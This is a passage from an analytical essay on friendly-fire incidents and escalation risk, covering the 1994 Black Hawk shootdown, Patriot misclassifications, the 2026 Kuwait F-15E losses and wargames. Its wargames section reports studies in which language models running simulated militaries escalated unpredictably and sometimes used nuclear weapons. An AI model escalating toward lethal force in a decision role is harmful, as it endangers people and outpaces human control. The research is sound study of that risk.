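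The Navy replaced the captain in January 2025. The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not say whether the Navy removed him for cause. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who endorsed the report as fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

The *Gettysburg*'s crew lacked information that others had. In the 1994 shootdown over northern Iraq, the pilots also lacked information they needed, even though they were on the radio with people who had it. On 14 April, two US Air Force F-15 fighters destroyed two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish staff who worked for a mission protecting Iraq's Kurds. Iraqi aircraft were not allowed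 to fly in northern Iraq.

The helicopters and fighters belonged to different commands within the same operation. The fighters were supposed to enter the zone first each day and check that it was clear, but Army helicopters routinely flew in before them. The F-15 pilots did not expect to find friendly aircraft there.

The two groups had also stopped using the same settings. Aircraft were meant to change one of their IFF codes on entering the zone, but the helicopters were still transmitting the code for outside it. A second, encrypted IFF mode briefly gave the lead fighter pilot a friendly response and then nothing, and investigators never fully explained why. The helicopter crews were listening on the radio frequency for aircraft travelling to the zone, while the fighters were using the one for aircraft inside it. The helicopters also lacked the fighters' frequency-hopping radios, which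 were designed to resist jamming.

An American radar aircraft, the AWACS, was supposed to connect the helicopters and the fighters. One of its controllers had spoken to the helicopters, and its screens had shown them as friendly for part of their flight before they descended among the mountains. Another controller handled the fighters. When the lead fighter pilot reported a contact, that controller said he saw nothing there. When the pilot reported it again, the controller confirmed radar returns but did not say whose they were.

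The fighters then flew past to identify the helicopters. The lead pilot took them for Hinds, a Soviet-made type that Iraq used. The Black Hawks carried fuel tanks on short wings, which made them look more like Hinds than usual. The lead pilot called out two Hinds, and his wingman answered that he saw two. The wingman later explained that he meant two helicopters, but the lead pilot took the reply as agreement that they were Hinds. The controller acknowledged the report of Hinds and added nothing. About eight minutes after the first radar contact, each fighter shot down one helicopter.

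The controllers spoke to the pilots but said nothing about friendly helicopters, and the pilots took that as assent. The pilots had reason to expect a warning, because preventing such mistakes was part of the AWACS crew's job. The controllers had reason to think that the pilots, who had just flown past the helicopters, could see what they were. Each side relied on the other to catch a mistake. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the lead pilot's was the only judgement, and everyone else's replies merely seemed to confirm it.

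Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, argues in *Friendly Fire* (2000) that no single gross failure caused the shootdown. Each unit had gradually moved from the written rules towards whatever worked for its own daily tasks, while assuming that the others still followed the rules. This went unnoticed for years because the units seldom depended closely on each other. The argument explains the mismatched codes and frequencies well. It is less useful for explaining the last minutes, when a question such as "Do we have any helicopters there?" would probably have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

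### Why nobody called a halt

Fear of superiors explains at most some of these failures. Rank may have kept sailors on the *Gettysburg* quiet, since the captain held the authority to fire. The wingman over Iraq, however, was the lead pilot's own squadron commander. Over Überlingen, the copilot with no duties on the flight spoke up twice, but his superiors kept descending.

Having more people on watch can also make each of them less likely to speak. Suppose ten people notice something odd and each independently has a 20% chance of challenging the decision. The chance that at least one does is 89%. If each person assumes that somebody better informed would already have spoken, and their chance of speaking drops to 5%, the chance that anyone speaks falls to 40%. The silence of nine colleagues then looks like support for firing, though possibly none of them has formed an opinion.

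On military firing ranges, anyone of any rank who sees a danger may call a cease-fire, and everyone must stop at once. A ship under attack can't adopt this rule unchanged, because a mistaken cease-fire could let a real missile through. A narrower version would let anyone stop fire at one named contact for a few seconds, and require the next person in the chain to confirm or cancel the hold aloud. This would have been more useful for the second jet than the first, since people were already reporting friendly fire when the cruiser launched its second missile.

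### Machines that supplied the wrong label

In the Red Sea and over Iraq, people made the wrong identification, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, software did. The Patriot, an American ground-based missile system, tracks and classifies objects in the air and can engage them with little human input. On 23 March, a Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

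The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the aircraft's IFF had probably failed and that the battery was missing some IFF codes and did not have full communications with its headquarters. It also found that the battery's crew had trained to recognise threats but not to spot false alarms. Like the scout's crew, they needed drills that included some wrong calls.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2005. It described Patriot operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software, and called for giving them more control. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units. Friendly aircraft came under a Patriot's radar so often that even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to cause a death eventually. A test with equal numbers of friendly and enemy aircraft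 would have made the system look far safer than it was.

One of these misreadings also led a friendly pilot to fire in response. Between the two fatal cases, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a hostile radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, and damaged it without injuring anyone. The lock was real, but his equipment had misidentified the radar as hostile.

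### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Less is known about the loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by the American command for the Middle East, says that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot the jets down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The statement, which Iran Watch (2026) reproduces under the same title, adds that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that figures from the US Congressional Research Service also listed the jets as friendly-fire losses.

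Press accounts give more detail, but they rely on unnamed officials. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot was suspected of firing one missile at each jet. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, Romanian coverage of the same report, adds that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15s hostile when they appeared on radar. The term "air defences" could cover a fighter as well as a ground battery, so the two versions may be compatible. Neither version explains what the jets' identity signals showed.

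If the press accounts are right, one mistaken identification brought down three aircraft, because the pilot's second and third shots relied on the same judgement as his first. An opponent can also exploit a friendly-fire accident it did not cause. Zee News also reports that Iran's armed forces claimed to have hit an American aircraft that crashed in Kuwait, but General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said that hostile fire had not brought the jets down. If American commanders had believed Iran's claim, they might have looked for an Iranian weapon that could reach Kuwait's airspace and planned strikes against it.

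Uncrewed aircraft are also at risk from their own side. A Business Insider article reprinted by Ubiratã Online reports that a German warship targeted an American Reaper drone over the Red Sea in February 2024, but a radar fault kept its missiles from reaching the drone. The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter* describes a possible case involving a crewed jet near Oman. The pilot survived, and the military was still investigating the cause.

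### When the misread party is an opponent

Friendly-fire accidents usually stop once somebody recognises the mistake, because the two sides share a commander or an alliance and neither wants to fight the other. The American command thanked Kuwait's forces for their support in its statement on the F-15E losses. Opponents find it much harder to believe that an attack was a mistake, because a government that had just destroyed another's ship would call it an accident either way.

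The fourth step of the sequence also works differently between opposing countries. When the *Gettysburg* fired at a friendly jet, other crews could wrongly infer that an enemy was nearby. But if a country fires at an opponent's aircraft by mistake, the opponent correctly sees that it is under attack and is wrong only about why. Its response is then real evidence of hostility, which makes the first country's mistaken belief true.

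Air-defence crews who expect retaliation are more likely to misidentify an aircraft. On 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops and prepared for an American reply. A few hours later, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. According to an Iranian commander, the operator mistook it for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. If it had been a crewed American aircraft, the same mistake could have restarted the exchange that both governments were trying to end.

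Whether an exchange of attacks grows depends largely on how each response compares with the one before. If each side answers with 1.25 times the harm it has just suffered, perhaps because injuries feel larger to those who receive them, the harm per attack grows more than ninefold after ten responses. If each side answers with 0.8 times the harm, it falls to about a tenth. Speed doesn't change these figures, but it determines how many responses take place before anyone can step in. Ten responses take 20 seconds if machines need two seconds each, and ten hours if governments need an hour each.

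### Wargames with autonomous forces

There has never been a crisis between two heavily automated militaries, so researchers have used wargames, in which people or programs play the parties to an invented conflict. The best known is described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It was set in a future where autonomous weapons were common. Players represented countries in a confrontation involving the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea, and could choose how much their systems did without human approval.

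The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, because forces allowed to act on their own responded to an unforeseen event before anyone could decide whether a response was wise. Players had also let forces act on their own to show resolve. When one country does this, its opponent has a reason to do the same, and both then have less time to correct a mistake. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones, because putting people at risk shows commitment.

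This was a single game, and the researchers treated its results as ideas to investigate further. Different players might have kept their weapons under closer control. The game shows one way unintended escalation can happen, but not how often it would.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, designed a more controlled test. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he ran the same kind of crisis with different groups of military professionals and varied whether an opponent had shot down a crewed aircraft or a drone. Groups that had lost a drone had no deaths to avenge, felt less pressure to respond with force, and escalated less. Matched games make it more likely that the type of aircraft caused the difference, though a few groups around a table can't reproduce the public anger a government would face.

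Other researchers have put language models in command. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had a single model run eight simulated countries over 14 simulated days. They tested five models this way, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even in a scenario with no initial conflict. Some occasionally used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared how models and more than 100 national-security experts responded to an invented crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed on some important actions. The models' choices barely changed when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

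Newer models have not been consistently more cautious. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, matched three of them against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. In 86%, an accident made at least one action more severe than the model had chosen. The models were openly playing a game with no real lives at stake, and the scenarios centred on nuclear threats, so the 95% is weak evidence of how a government using such a model would behave. The accidents are more informative because they left the opposing model to judge intentions from actions alone.

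### Speed and restraint

Machine speed can contribute to escalation because fast systems can run through many responses before a leader hears about the first. But people can also make the first mistake on their own, even when the machine is right. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its combat system recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. In the Red Sea, the officer running the strike group's watch let almost five minutes pass without ordering a cease-fire. Slower weapons would have helped only if somebody had used the extra time to check.

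The main counterargument is that leaders have more room for restraint when they lose equipment rather than crew. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone over the Gulf. President Trump approved a strike and then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. His decision fits the results of Lin-Greenberg's games. But this is one case, and he might have had other reasons for holding back.

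Restraint after each incident may also encourage more incidents. Governments send drones to places where they would not risk a pilot, and opponents may feel freer to shoot at them. Suppose 30% of attacks on crewed aircraft lead to wider fighting, compared with 10% of attacks on drones. Drones would then reduce the number of escalations only if they were attacked less than three times as often as crewed aircraft.

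Both arguments can be true, because one is about who decides how to respond and the other is about who was aboard the lost vehicle.

| | People decide on the response | Machines respond at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A crewed vehicle is lost** | Leaders have time to ask what happened, but deaths push them to retaliate | Retaliation may kill people before anyone has established the cause |
| **An uncrewed vehicle is lost** | Leaders have the most room to hold back | Restraint occurs only if the designers built it in |

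Trump called off the 2019 strike because he had time to learn that nobody had died and to ask how many people it would kill. A weapon that returns fire within two seconds leaves no time for such questions. It may also treat a destroyed drone like a destroyed ship, unless its designers have programmed it to distinguish them. Replacing crews with machines therefore encourages restraint most when people still decide whether to retaliate.

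Financial exchanges offer a partial model for slowing machines down. When automated trading drove American share prices into a sudden collapse on 6 May 2010, an exchange's automatic five-second pause in trading helped stop the fall. Two militaries have no exchange above them to impose a pause, and each would fear that the other would use it to strike. A ship also can't wait five seconds to defend itself against a missile three seconds away. But only the decision to shoot down the missile has to be made in seconds, so a navy could let its machines do that at once and require a person to approve any attack on whoever launched it.
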